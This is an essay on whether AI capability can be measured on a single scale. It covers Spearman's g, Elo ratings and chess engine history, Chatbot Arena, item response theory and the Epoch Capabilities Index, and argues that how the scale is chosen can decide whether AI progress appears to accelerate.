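Even ranking by intelligence assumes that it varies along a single dimension. The main evidence for this comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He inferred a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on every mental test. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity or a convenient summary of the correlations.

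Either way, g describes how people differ from one another. Height and weight are also correlated among people, closely enough that "big" is often an adequate description. But this doesn't settle whether a giraffe is bigger than a hippopotamus, since the giraffe is taller and the hippopotamus is usually heavier. Correlations within a population also miss whatever its members have in common. If everyone could recognise a chair equally well, that ability would correlate with nothing and contribute nothing to g, but a machine might lack it.

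In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) apply this to AI. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody should conclude that they have a human's general ability to cope with the world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that the puzzles in such tests correlate, at best, with one type of cognitive capacity "in one species".

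Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize the linear model of intelligence, which places narrow AI, human beings and superintelligence on one line. They note that the model concerns ranking, not speed, but that predictions of explosive growth depend on it. Without a single ordering to plot against time, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". They understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are many kinds of goals and environments. To get one number, a researcher would have to list the types of task, weight them, score a system on each and combine the scores. They argue that no list or set of weights is uniquely correct. Model X might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

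The ranking of two systems does not always depend on how their abilities are weighted. If one system is better at everything, all sensible weightings give the same order, and if abilities rise and fall together, most weightings nearly agree. The argument against a single scale is therefore stronger the more uneven the abilities of AI systems are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to remain uneven because machines have a different architecture and history from ours. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from 2025, when researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis picked were rather small. All the models they tested did substantially worse, although a person who can do the sum would usually ignore the remark. Later models may not have this weakness, so the example supports caution about generalising from one test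 more than it supports a forecast that abilities will stay uneven.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that similar disagreements run through AI research. When larger models improve at many tasks, researchers who believe in a single universal capacity see progress towards it, while pluralists see separate gains on separate benchmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If every mental strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species qualifies, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

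People who think advanced AI is dangerous can accept most of the case against the linear model. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no in a section titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*. They grant that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans still far outclass chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and us.

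This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger depends on a single scale. Chimpanzees climb better than people, but climbing did not decide which species would control the other's habitat. The reply does not support claims about growth, because one can recognise a large gap between two kinds of mind without knowing how fast it opened or whether it widened at an increasing rate.

### Two abilities and their total

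An example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a machine checks 10 proofs an hour and folds 10 shirts an hour. Its proof-checking speed doubles every year, but its shirt-folding speed stays the same. A person can do 30 of either in an hour. Both abilities are measured by counts with a true zero, so the only remaining problem is how to combine them.

| How the total is formed | Years 0 to 4 | Yearly growth | First year ahead of the person |
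|---|---|---|---|
| 90% proofs, 10% shirts | 10, 19, 37, 73, 145 | 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% | 2 |
| 50% proofs, 50% shirts | 10, 15, 25, 45, 85 | 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% | 3 |
| 10% proofs, 90% shirts | 10, 11, 13, 17, 25 | 10%, 18%, 31%, 47% | 5 |
| Square root of proofs × shirts | 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 | 41% every year | 4 |
| The lower of the two | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0% | Never |

In the first three rows, the growth rate of the total rises every year even though neither ability's growth rate does. Proofs make up a growing share of the total, so its growth rate rises towards theirs. A forecaster who saw only the total could mistake this for super-exponential growth, although the rate never exceeds 100 percent a year and so fails Ord's stricter test. The choice of unit also affects the result, because counting shirts by the dozen would shrink their contribution to the sum, just as a lower weight would.

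Multiplying the abilities, as one multiplies lengths to get an area, removes the dependence on units and makes the growth rate constant. Togelius mentions area and volume as possible models for intelligence but doubts there is evidence for them. The growth rate still depends on the weights, which are now exponents. With an exponent of 0.9 on proofs and 0.1 on shirts, the product grows by 87 percent a year, and with the exponents swapped it grows by 7 percent. The last row suits a job that requires both skills equally, where being better at one doesn't help.

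Some comparisons need no weights. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Each year's machine dominates its predecessor, so it can't rank lower under any choice of weights. But from year 2 on, the machine is better than the person at proofs and worse at shirts, so which of them ranks higher depends on the rule.

Dominance, where one system leads another in every ability, becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence, has about ten broad abilities. If ten abilities were unrelated and two systems were equally likely to lead in each, one system would lead in all ten in 1 of 512 comparisons on average. Correlations between abilities make dominance more common, which is why a single ranking loses less information about people than it would about people and machines together.

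Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Its arrival date therefore depends on the ability machines are slowest to acquire, however quickly their other abilities grow.

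## Elo ratings and the odds of winning

In chess nobody has to decide how to weight proofs against shirts, because two players can sit down and see who wins. The physicist Arpad Elo built a rating system on this, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the international federation, FIDE, in 1970. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, the formula in common use today gives A's expected score in a game as

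E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Only the gap between the ratings matters, so the zero is a convention, as it is for IQ, and a player at 2800 is not twice as good as one at 1400.

Behind the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive *strength*, s. The odds that A beats B are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with strength 3 wins three games for every one won by a player with strength 1. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, stretched and shifted:

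R = 400 · log₁₀ s + constant

Strength has a true zero, since a player with no strength would lose to everybody. Ratios of strength are also meaningful, because doubling a player's strength doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent. On the Elo scale, zero strength lies at minus infinity, just as absolute zero does on Thomson's first temperature scale. Adding 100 points to every rating multiplies every strength by 1.78, which only changes the unit of strength.

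Chess therefore has a procedure, which general intelligence lacks, for testing whether B exceeds A by the same factor as D exceeds C. The test is to have each pair play a few thousand games and compare the odds of winning.

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

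Every gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and a gain of about 120 points doubles them. If a program gains a steady 50 points a year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 33 percent a year (a factor of 10^(50/400), or 1.33) and double about every 2.4 years.

### The chess engine record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another for decades and published their ratings until the end of 2023. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) draws mainly on these ratings. The table converts the top program's rating at the end of selected years into strength, expressed as a multiple of the 1984 leader's strength. Each yearly figure is an average over the period since the previous row.

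| Year | Top rating | Points gained per year | Strength | Yearly growth in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | | 1 | |
| 1990 | 2138 | 85 | 19 | 63% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 47 | 275 | 31% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 62 | 9,800 | 43% |
| 2020 | 3573 | 35 | 72,000 | 22% |
| 2023 | 3586 | 4 | 77,000 | 3% |

From 1984 to 2020 the top rating rose by an average of 54 points a year, so strength grew by 36 percent a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the same record as a linear trend in Elo. Both descriptions are correct, but they differ on the 2010s. Engines gained Elo points little more than half as fast as in the decade before, but their gain in strength was more than six times as large, even though the growth rate of strength fell by half.

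Each rating on the list also depends on both the program and the computer it ran on. In 2008 the top rating jumped by 303 points when a new version of the program Rybka appeared on a much faster processor. AI Impacts counts this jump as four years of ordinary progress, and the top rating then hardly moved until 2014.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied a longer history, from 1957 to 2019, in which chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. They conclude that chess, like the other fields they studied, needs exponentially more computing power for linear improvement, whereas economists usually assume a power law. But a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so if strength is measured by those odds, it follows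 a power law in computing power, with an exponent of roughly 0.6.

Ord thinks papers cause confusion when they claim that chess AI is improving only linearly, unlike AI in some other domains. They could equally report exponential improvement in the odds of beating a fixed player, and he finds it unclear which description is better. If one researcher measures chess in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale, and another measures a different skill on a non-logarithmic scale, the difference between their curves may come entirely from the scales.

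Chess has at least one ratio scale besides odds. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts the rating gains of Stockfish, a leading chess program, into software efficiency, meaning the hardware speed-up that would have produced the same gain. The paper uses the factor exp(ΔE/142.987) for a gain of ΔE points, so a gain of 100 points doubles efficiency but multiplies the odds by only 1.78.

### Whether the odds multiply

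The figure of 72,000 for 2020 comes from a chain of comparisons, in which each program played others near its own level and the model multiplied the odds along the chain. Testing it directly would have required the 2020 leader to play its 1984 predecessor hundreds of thousands of times. The method is valid only if odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 9 to 1.

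That is an empirical claim, and it can be false even when the ranking is consistent. A's odds of beating C might be only 5 to 1. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), whose subtitle describes real-world games as "transitive, not additive", proposes a model for such cases. The model gives the usual Elo score where that score fits, but otherwise gives each player more than one number, which makes progress harder to plot on a single line.

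The odds also depend on the assumed curve. Elo himself assumed that a player's performance follows a bell curve from game to game, and FIDE still uses his table. The bell curve and the formula above give nearly the same odds for a gap of 200 points, but for a gap of 800, the formula gives 100 to 1 and the bell curve about 390 to 1. Large ratios of strength therefore depend heavily on the part of the curve where upsets are too rare to check it well.

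In human chess, the spacing between ratings was demonstrably too wide. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas (2023) compared predictions with results since January 2022 and found that favourites scored well below expectation. He blamed the excess spread mainly on the formula for newcomers' first ratings, which had drained points from established players.

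FIDE's remedy, which took effect on 1 March 2024, was to add 0.40 × (2000 − rating) to every rating between 1000 and 2000 (*New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). This was a monotone rescaling. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, Sonas aimed to change the spacing between ratings without affecting their order. Before the change, a player rated 1500 was the favourite at almost 18 to 1 against a player rated 1000. Their ratings became 1700 and 1400, and the odds fell to under 6 to 1, although neither had played a game. Unlike the relabellings of test scores, this rescaling could be checked against game results. In Sonas's simulations, it closed about two thirds of the gap between predicted and actual results.

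Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the SSDF lowered its list by hand seven times between 1985 and 2000, by about 280 points in all, to match human ratings. Lowering every rating by the same amount does not change the odds between players, but a history that combines ratings from before and after such a change will understate progress.

A difference in spread between pools is more serious. Tomic (2000) argued in a forum post, *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, that games between engines exaggerate their differences, because the engines share the same main strengths and so the better one keeps winning in the same way. If the rating gaps between engines were twice as wide in games against each other as in games against people, a tenfold advantage in odds against people would appear as a hundredfold one. Correcting for this would lower a growth rate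 of 36 percent a year to 17 percent.

Elo ratings can rank players in the wrong order when their results form a cycle. Suppose A beats B in nine games out of ten, B beats C as often, and C beats A as often. If a tournament includes only the pairings A–B and B–C, A ends up 763 points above C and is predicted to score almost 99 percent against C, even though C usually wins. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that in games with cycles the final ratings depend on who plays whom. This is less worrying for the best engines than for average ones. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier research that compares real games to a spinning top, with many cycles at medium skill and very few at the highest levels.

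### Draws, perfection and infinite odds

A draw counts as half a win, so a player with an expected score of 75 percent might win three games for every loss, with no draws, or win half the games and draw the rest. The Elo gap is 191 points in both cases. In a game with draws, the "odds" are therefore a ratio of points rather than of wins to losses. If only decisive games counted, the odds in the second case would be infinite.

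Strong engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them begin from unbalanced ones. This makes it easier to tell which engine is better, but it also changes the contest, and the engines' measured strengths depend on the contest. Its length matters too, even without draws. A player with 2 to 1 odds of winning a single game has odds of about 2.9 to 1 of winning a best-of-three match. A claim that a program is "twice as strong" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the contest.

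Chess also has a limit that an exponential trend ignores, because nobody can play better than perfectly. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), lecture notes from a University at Buffalo chess seminar, defines a strategy as top-class if it can expect at least 25 percent of the points against every possible opponent. According to the notes, the best programs plausibly qualify already, provided they vary their moves a little at random. If Stockfish 17 does, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it, which puts the ceiling no higher than the 3800s. The best possible player would then be at most about three times as strong as Stockfish 17. Ratings on the Swedish list barely changed after 2020, which would fit an approaching ceiling, but three years of one list are weak evidence.

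An engine that never loses or draws against a person has infinite odds of winning, so it is infinitely better than people on the strength scale. Two such engines would have identical results against people, even if one beat the other nine times out of ten. A thousand straight wins also can't distinguish odds of 10,000 to 1 from odds of a million to 1. Raters can give such an engine a finite rating only because it loses or draws some games against other engines. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish 13 at 3547, which is 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. Taken literally, this gap implies that Carlsen would score about one point in 47 games, but the two ratings come from different pools of players.

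An engine's infinite odds of beating people mean that people are no longer useful opponents for measuring it, not that its moves are infinitely better. Another measure is how often a player chooses the move that a strong engine prefers. On this measure, no player can score more than twice as high as one who chooses that move half the time.

The Buffalo notes give some evidence that, among human players, the share of moves that match the engine's rises in a straight line with Elo, while the average size of errors falls in a straight line. This is a reason to prefer Elo to strength as a scale of the quality of play. The two lines can't both stay straight, though, because the first reaches a perfect match with the engine above 5000 and the second reaches zero error at 3193 in the data for late 2024. The engine that judged the moves was itself rated only about 3100 to 3200, so the notes advise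 great caution above that level.

### Ratings from users' preferences

Developers apply the same method to chatbots by replacing the game with a vote. On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publish the results on an Elo-like scale. If one model is rated 120 points above another, the odds are about 2 to 1 that a user will prefer its answer, and this ratio is as meaningful as the one in chess.

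The odds of winning are a ratio of preferences, however, and they change with what users ask. Suppose model A wins 90 percent of votes on hard requests, while on easy ones both models answer well and the votes split evenly. If a fifth of requests are hard, A leads by 56 Elo points. If four fifths are hard, it leads by 263. A leaderboard could therefore show a widening gap between two models that had not changed, because users had started asking harder questions. Users may also reward a confident tone or an attractive layout.

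In chess, winning is the purpose of the activity, so the odds of winning come close to being the skill. In most other activities, the odds are a poorer measure of skill. A sprinter who always finishes a ten-second race a hundredth of a second ahead of the runner-up has infinite odds of beating him but is only about 0.1 percent faster. We can easily see that the odds exaggerate the difference in speed because we can time runners with a stopwatch.

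The odds of winning can also understate a large difference. Suppose two AI systems reconcile a company's accounts, and one fails on 10 percent of jobs while the other fails on 0.1 percent. If a manager compares their work job by job and tosses a coin whenever both succeed or both fail, the better system wins only 55 percent of the comparisons. It fails a hundredth as often but leads by only about 35 Elo points. If instead both systems always reconciled the accounts correctly but one wrote more pleasant reports, that system might win 90 percent of the comparisons and lead by 382 points.

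The accounts do not include an opponent, which Elo ratings require. One can treat each job as an opponent, but the odds of success then depend on which jobs are on the list. Item response theory treats test questions this way, using the same mathematics as Elo.

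## Item response theory and combined benchmark indices

A pupil who gets half the questions right on an easy exam may know less than one who gets a third right on a hard exam. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* traces the theory to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh and credits Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, with driving its later development.

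The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test taker's *latent ability*, C, and the question's difficulty, D:

chance of success = σ(C − D)

The *link function* σ is the curve that turns the gap into a chance. The usual choice is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is Elo's formula in different units. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has an even chance. To go from a chance p back to an ability, one takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and adds the difficulty. For a question of difficulty 0, this gives:

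| Chance of success | Odds | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 to 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |

The step from 50 to 88 percent therefore counts as twice the step from 27 to 50 percent.

Questions also differ in how well they separate strong test takers from weak ones. If getting a question right is largely luck, the chance of success rises only slowly with ability. Each question therefore has a second number in the theory, its *discrimination* or slope, α, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. With a slope of 2, the abilities in the table would be −0.5, 0 and 1.

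### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. The first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined such tests into a single scale that covers a wider range. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

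They treat a whole benchmark as though it were a single question and a model's score on it as the chance of success:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the model, and D and α are the difficulty and slope of the benchmark. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about a fifth of the possible pairings had a score. The fitting procedure started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty for extreme values. The formula contains no dates or computing budgets, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

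The benchmark scores don't determine the zero point or unit of the capability scale. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does dividing them all by some factor and multiplying the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, which puts o1-mini about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

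Epoch AI makes the two choices differently in its published index, the ECI, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*. GPT-5 is therefore 15 percent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index, but 35 or 46 percent above it in the paper's units, depending on which of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet releases is used. The ECI is at best an interval scale, so a percentage growth rate calculated from it has no meaning.

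Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved roughly linearly, gaining about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they repeated the fit 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year.

They also compared capability with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon fitted well, with an R² of 0.85 (where 1 is a perfect fit). Most single benchmarks did worse, and the median for the 18 with enough data was 0.62. The fitted line is

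time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

so a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, and a steady gain at that rate doubles it about every four months. The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, and both describe the same models.

A single number per model works fairly well for comparing models with each other. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. But some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests recognising places from pictures, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the picture benchmark.

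*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the single-number assumption on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers somewhat better than a general factor alone. Some answers remained correlated even with these factors included, which violates an assumption of item response theory. When questions are correlated in this way, a score counts the same information more than once. The ECI has a similar weakness, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding data.

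The scale fits people less well than it fits models. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the index and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. A single difficulty value cannot describe such a benchmark for both groups.

### What fixes the intervals

Differences on a scale can be compared only if nothing about the scale is arbitrary except its zero and unit. Lord (1952) raised early doubts about whether test scores meet this condition, showing in *A Theory of Test Scores* that the relation between score and ability depends on the difficulty of the questions and the correlations between them. The later chapter *Estimating True Score Distributions* makes this more precise by describing a person's expected score as a monotone rescaling of ability that differs for each test. Two benchmarks can therefore rank every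 model in the same order but space them differently. Item response theory is supposed to recover the spacing that raw scores distort.

Capability can also be rescaled, as long as the curves are rescaled with it. For example, suppose four models have capabilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 1. If we relabel every capability C as S = e^C, the logistic curve becomes S/(S + e^D), where D is the benchmark's difficulty.

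| C | S | Score from σ(C − 1) | Score from S/(S + e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 88% | 88% |

The two columns of scores agree, as they would for any other difficulty, because they use the same formula written in different symbols. If the models came out a year apart, progress is steady when measured in C and exponential when measured in S, and no benchmark result could show that either description is wrong.

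In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Lord (1975) reported that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in all six data sets available to him. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by transforming the ability scale. Slope is the rise in success per unit of ability, so stretching the top of the scale makes the curves there less steep.

Suppose slopes rise evenly from 1 for questions of difficulty 0 to 2 for questions of difficulty 4. Relabelling ability C as C + C²/8 brings each question's slope back to about 1 at its midpoint. A learner who gained one unit a year on the old scale, from 0 to 4, gains 1.13, 1.38, 1.63 and 1.88 on the new one. Learning that was steady on the old scale therefore accelerates on the new one, although the relabelling was meant only to even out the slopes.

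A defender of the ECI has a good reply to this. The ECI assumes that the curves of all benchmarks have the same shape once they are shifted and stretched, and this could turn out to be false. With only one benchmark, choosing the shape of its curve would simply define the scale, but with many, the choice for one restricts all the others. If benchmarks vary enough in both difficulty and slope, bending the scale will make their curves differ in shape. The intervals of the index would then follow from a fact about the benchmarks, just as equal degrees followed from the agreement of air thermometers.

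However, several link functions, the curves that relate capability to score, fit the data. Suppose four successive models score 27, 50, 88 and 99 percent on one benchmark. The next table uses three link functions to convert these scores into capability gains between successive models, with the first gain set to 1. The bell-curve version uses the area under a normal distribution. In the straight-line version, the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100 percent.

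| Link function | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Bell curve | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The last of the three steps is the largest under a logistic curve, the same size as the second under a bell curve, and the smallest under a straight line. When scores are near the top or bottom of a benchmark's range, the choice of link function alone can determine whether progress is speeding up.

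Ho and colleagues fitted the straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, to their real data. Its R² was 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve. The logistic curve did slightly better on two other standard measures of fit, and the two versions predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The researchers had chosen the logistic curve for convenience, as a smooth version of the straight line. The two nearly agree in the middle of a benchmark's range, and overlapping benchmarks let the fit rely mostly on middling scores, which limits the error from choosing the wrong curve. Epoch AI's current method helps ensure this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

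There is also little reason to expect the curves for different benchmarks to have the same shape. Ordinary item response theory fits a curve to each question, but the ECI fits one to each benchmark, and Ho and colleagues interpret its slope as reflecting how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. If a model always solved tasks below its level and always failed those above it, its score would be the share of tasks below its level, so the curve's shape would depend on which tasks the designers had included. Assuming a logistic curve for every benchmark would then mean assuming that every designer had spread the difficulties in the same bell-like pattern, just as IQ scoring involves assuming a bell curve of people.

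The shape of a benchmark's curve depends on the mix of task difficulties its designer chooses. If half the tasks are easy and half are very hard, scores will rise to 50 percent, stay there for a long time and then rise again. Errors in a benchmark also change its curve. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that 40 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath were faulty, so the index rescales the scores to make the highest reachable score, 60 percent, count as 100 percent. A raw score of 30 percent then becomes 50 percent, which moves the model's implied ability from below the benchmark's difficulty to equal to it.

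### Rasch, conjoint measurement and Mokken

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the version of the theory with the best claim to a true interval scale. In his model, published in 1960, all questions have the same slope, so a gain of one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, easy or hard. One can therefore compare two test takers without specifying the questions, just as doubling a chess player's strength doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent.

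The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A gain of ten index points therefore multiplies a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
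|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Whether WeirdML or ARC-AGI is harder depends on the model. A model at 140 on the index does better on WeirdML, while a model at 150 does better on ARC-AGI. A benchmark's "difficulty" is therefore only the index value at which a model would score 50 percent on it.

In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, which includes a test for whether results fit an additive form with two factors. Rasch's model has this form, with an AI model's ability and a benchmark's easiness as the factors. The test uses only the order of the results, so it doesn't require assuming a link function.

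Its simplest condition is that all models should find the same benchmarks easier, which WeirdML and ARC-AGI violate. A more demanding one, called double cancellation, compares three models with three benchmarks. Consider these made-up scores:

| | Hard benchmark | Medium benchmark | Easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Middling model | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Strong model | 55% | 75% | 90% |

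Everything here is in a consistent order, since scores rise along every row and down every column. Suppose, then, that each score depends on ability plus easiness. The middling model does better on the hard benchmark (35%) than the weak model does on the medium one (30%), so

middling + hard > weak + medium

The strong model does better on the medium benchmark (75%) than the middling model does on the easy one (70%), so

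strong + medium > middling + easy

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

strong + hard > weak + easy

The strong model should therefore score more than 60 percent on the hard benchmark, but it scores 55. No values for ability and easiness, with any increasing link function, can produce this table. The table would have passed if the score had been 65.

If models and benchmarks passed such tests across a finely graded range, the order of the scores would determine the sizes of the gaps between abilities, up to a choice of zero and unit. This would be a discovery about AI systems. Because scores contain random error, one failure among thousands of comparisons would prove little, so researchers would need repeated runs and a statistical test. Michell's objection to discarding awkward questions would also apply to benchmarks.

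Even complete success would leave open the choice between a scale and its exponential, as with Elo points and playing strength. Rasch's model adds a natural unit, the odds of success, which gives a ratio scale for those odds. But the model does not determine whether the odds or their logarithm better represents intelligence.

In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken dropped the assumption about the shape of the curve. His model requires only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, and a stricter version adds that the curves of different questions must not cross. Far more tests satisfy these conditions than satisfy Rasch's. A higher total of right answers still points to higher ability, so the model can rank test takers. But any rescaling that preserves the order of abilities fits the conditions equally well, so the scale is ordinal. The sizes of the gaps between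 ECI scores therefore come from the assumption about shape that Mokken dropped.

### Joining school tests across grades

For a century, schools have tried to combine tests for different grades into a single scale. Eight-year-olds and thirteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so test makers give neighbouring grades some questions in common and use those questions to link the tests. The ECI similarly links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both.

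The results depend on the scaling method. In the 1920s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone converted the proportion of each age group that passed a question into a point on a bell curve, then used the questions that groups had in common to place them on one scale. His method assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each group. Item response theory instead involves an assumption about the shape of each question's curve, which relates ability to the chance of a correct answer.

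In 1984 H. D. Hoover, who worked on a widely used series of tests at the University of Iowa, objected to scales based on item response theory that showed the spread of scores shrinking in higher grades. Taken literally, these scales implied that weak pupils were catching up with strong ones as they moved through school, which he found hard to believe. In 1986 Wendy Yen, a psychometrician at a rival test publisher, compared item response theory with Thurstone's method. Thurstone's method tended to make the spread grow with grade, while item response theory tended to make it shrink.

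Bond and Lang showed that relabelling test scores can shrink or widen a gap between pupils without changing their ranking. Relabelling can also determine whether the average pupil's growth appears to slow down or speed up with age.

Schools can't send an eighth grader back to third grade to sit a new test, but AI developers can keep an old model unchanged and run it on a benchmark released years later. In principle, researchers could test every model on every benchmark. The extra scores would be of limited help, because when an old model gets everything wrong on a new benchmark, its score doesn't show how far below the benchmark's level it is. Comparing models far apart in ability would still require models in between, and any error in the assumed curve relating ability to score would build up across those comparisons.

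Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate it, since few models have yet done well on these benchmarks and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. *Artificiality's First Exam* argues more generally that a problem's difficulty can't be estimated from test takers until at least one of them has solved it.

### What a point on the index means

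Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* on the index that absolute values have no meaning. It compares the scale to Elo and describes it as linear, so in theory a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It also says that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress.

Within the statistical model, the equality has a definite meaning. For example, one benchmark might have a difficulty of 105 and another a difficulty of 145, both with a slope of 0.1. An AI model that goes from 100 to 110 would raise its score on the first from 38 to 62 percent, and one that goes from 140 to 150 would do the same on the second. But slope is measured per point of the index. If someone relabelled the upper part of the scale so that every point there became two, the second benchmark would have a slope of 0.05 and no longer count as equally steep. Judging the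 benchmarks equally steep therefore requires already knowing that the points are equal. The statistical model avoids this circularity by assuming that all benchmarks have curves of one known shape.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated capabilities whose growth rate doubled at a chosen date, generated benchmark scores from them and ran the analysis. With moderate noise, and if all models sped up, the method detected the change within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so they recommend it only as an initial warning. Because the researchers built definite intervals between capability levels into the simulated data, the test shows that the method can recover such intervals when they exist, but not that the capabilities of real models have them.

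In *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026, Gregory Lewis concludes that AI capability has "no good y-axis". He grants that a single ranking of models works reasonably well, but he thinks the link function arbitrarily sets the distances between models.

He considers the choice of link function a fairly minor problem in itself, because replacing each model's index value with its rank produces similar graphs, and the values and ranks correlate at about 0.97. But the choice matters more for judging acceleration, since a correlation that high is compatible with progress either speeding up or not. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 correlate with their squares at 0.98, although the numbers rise by 1 each time and the squares rise by 3, 5, 7 and 9.

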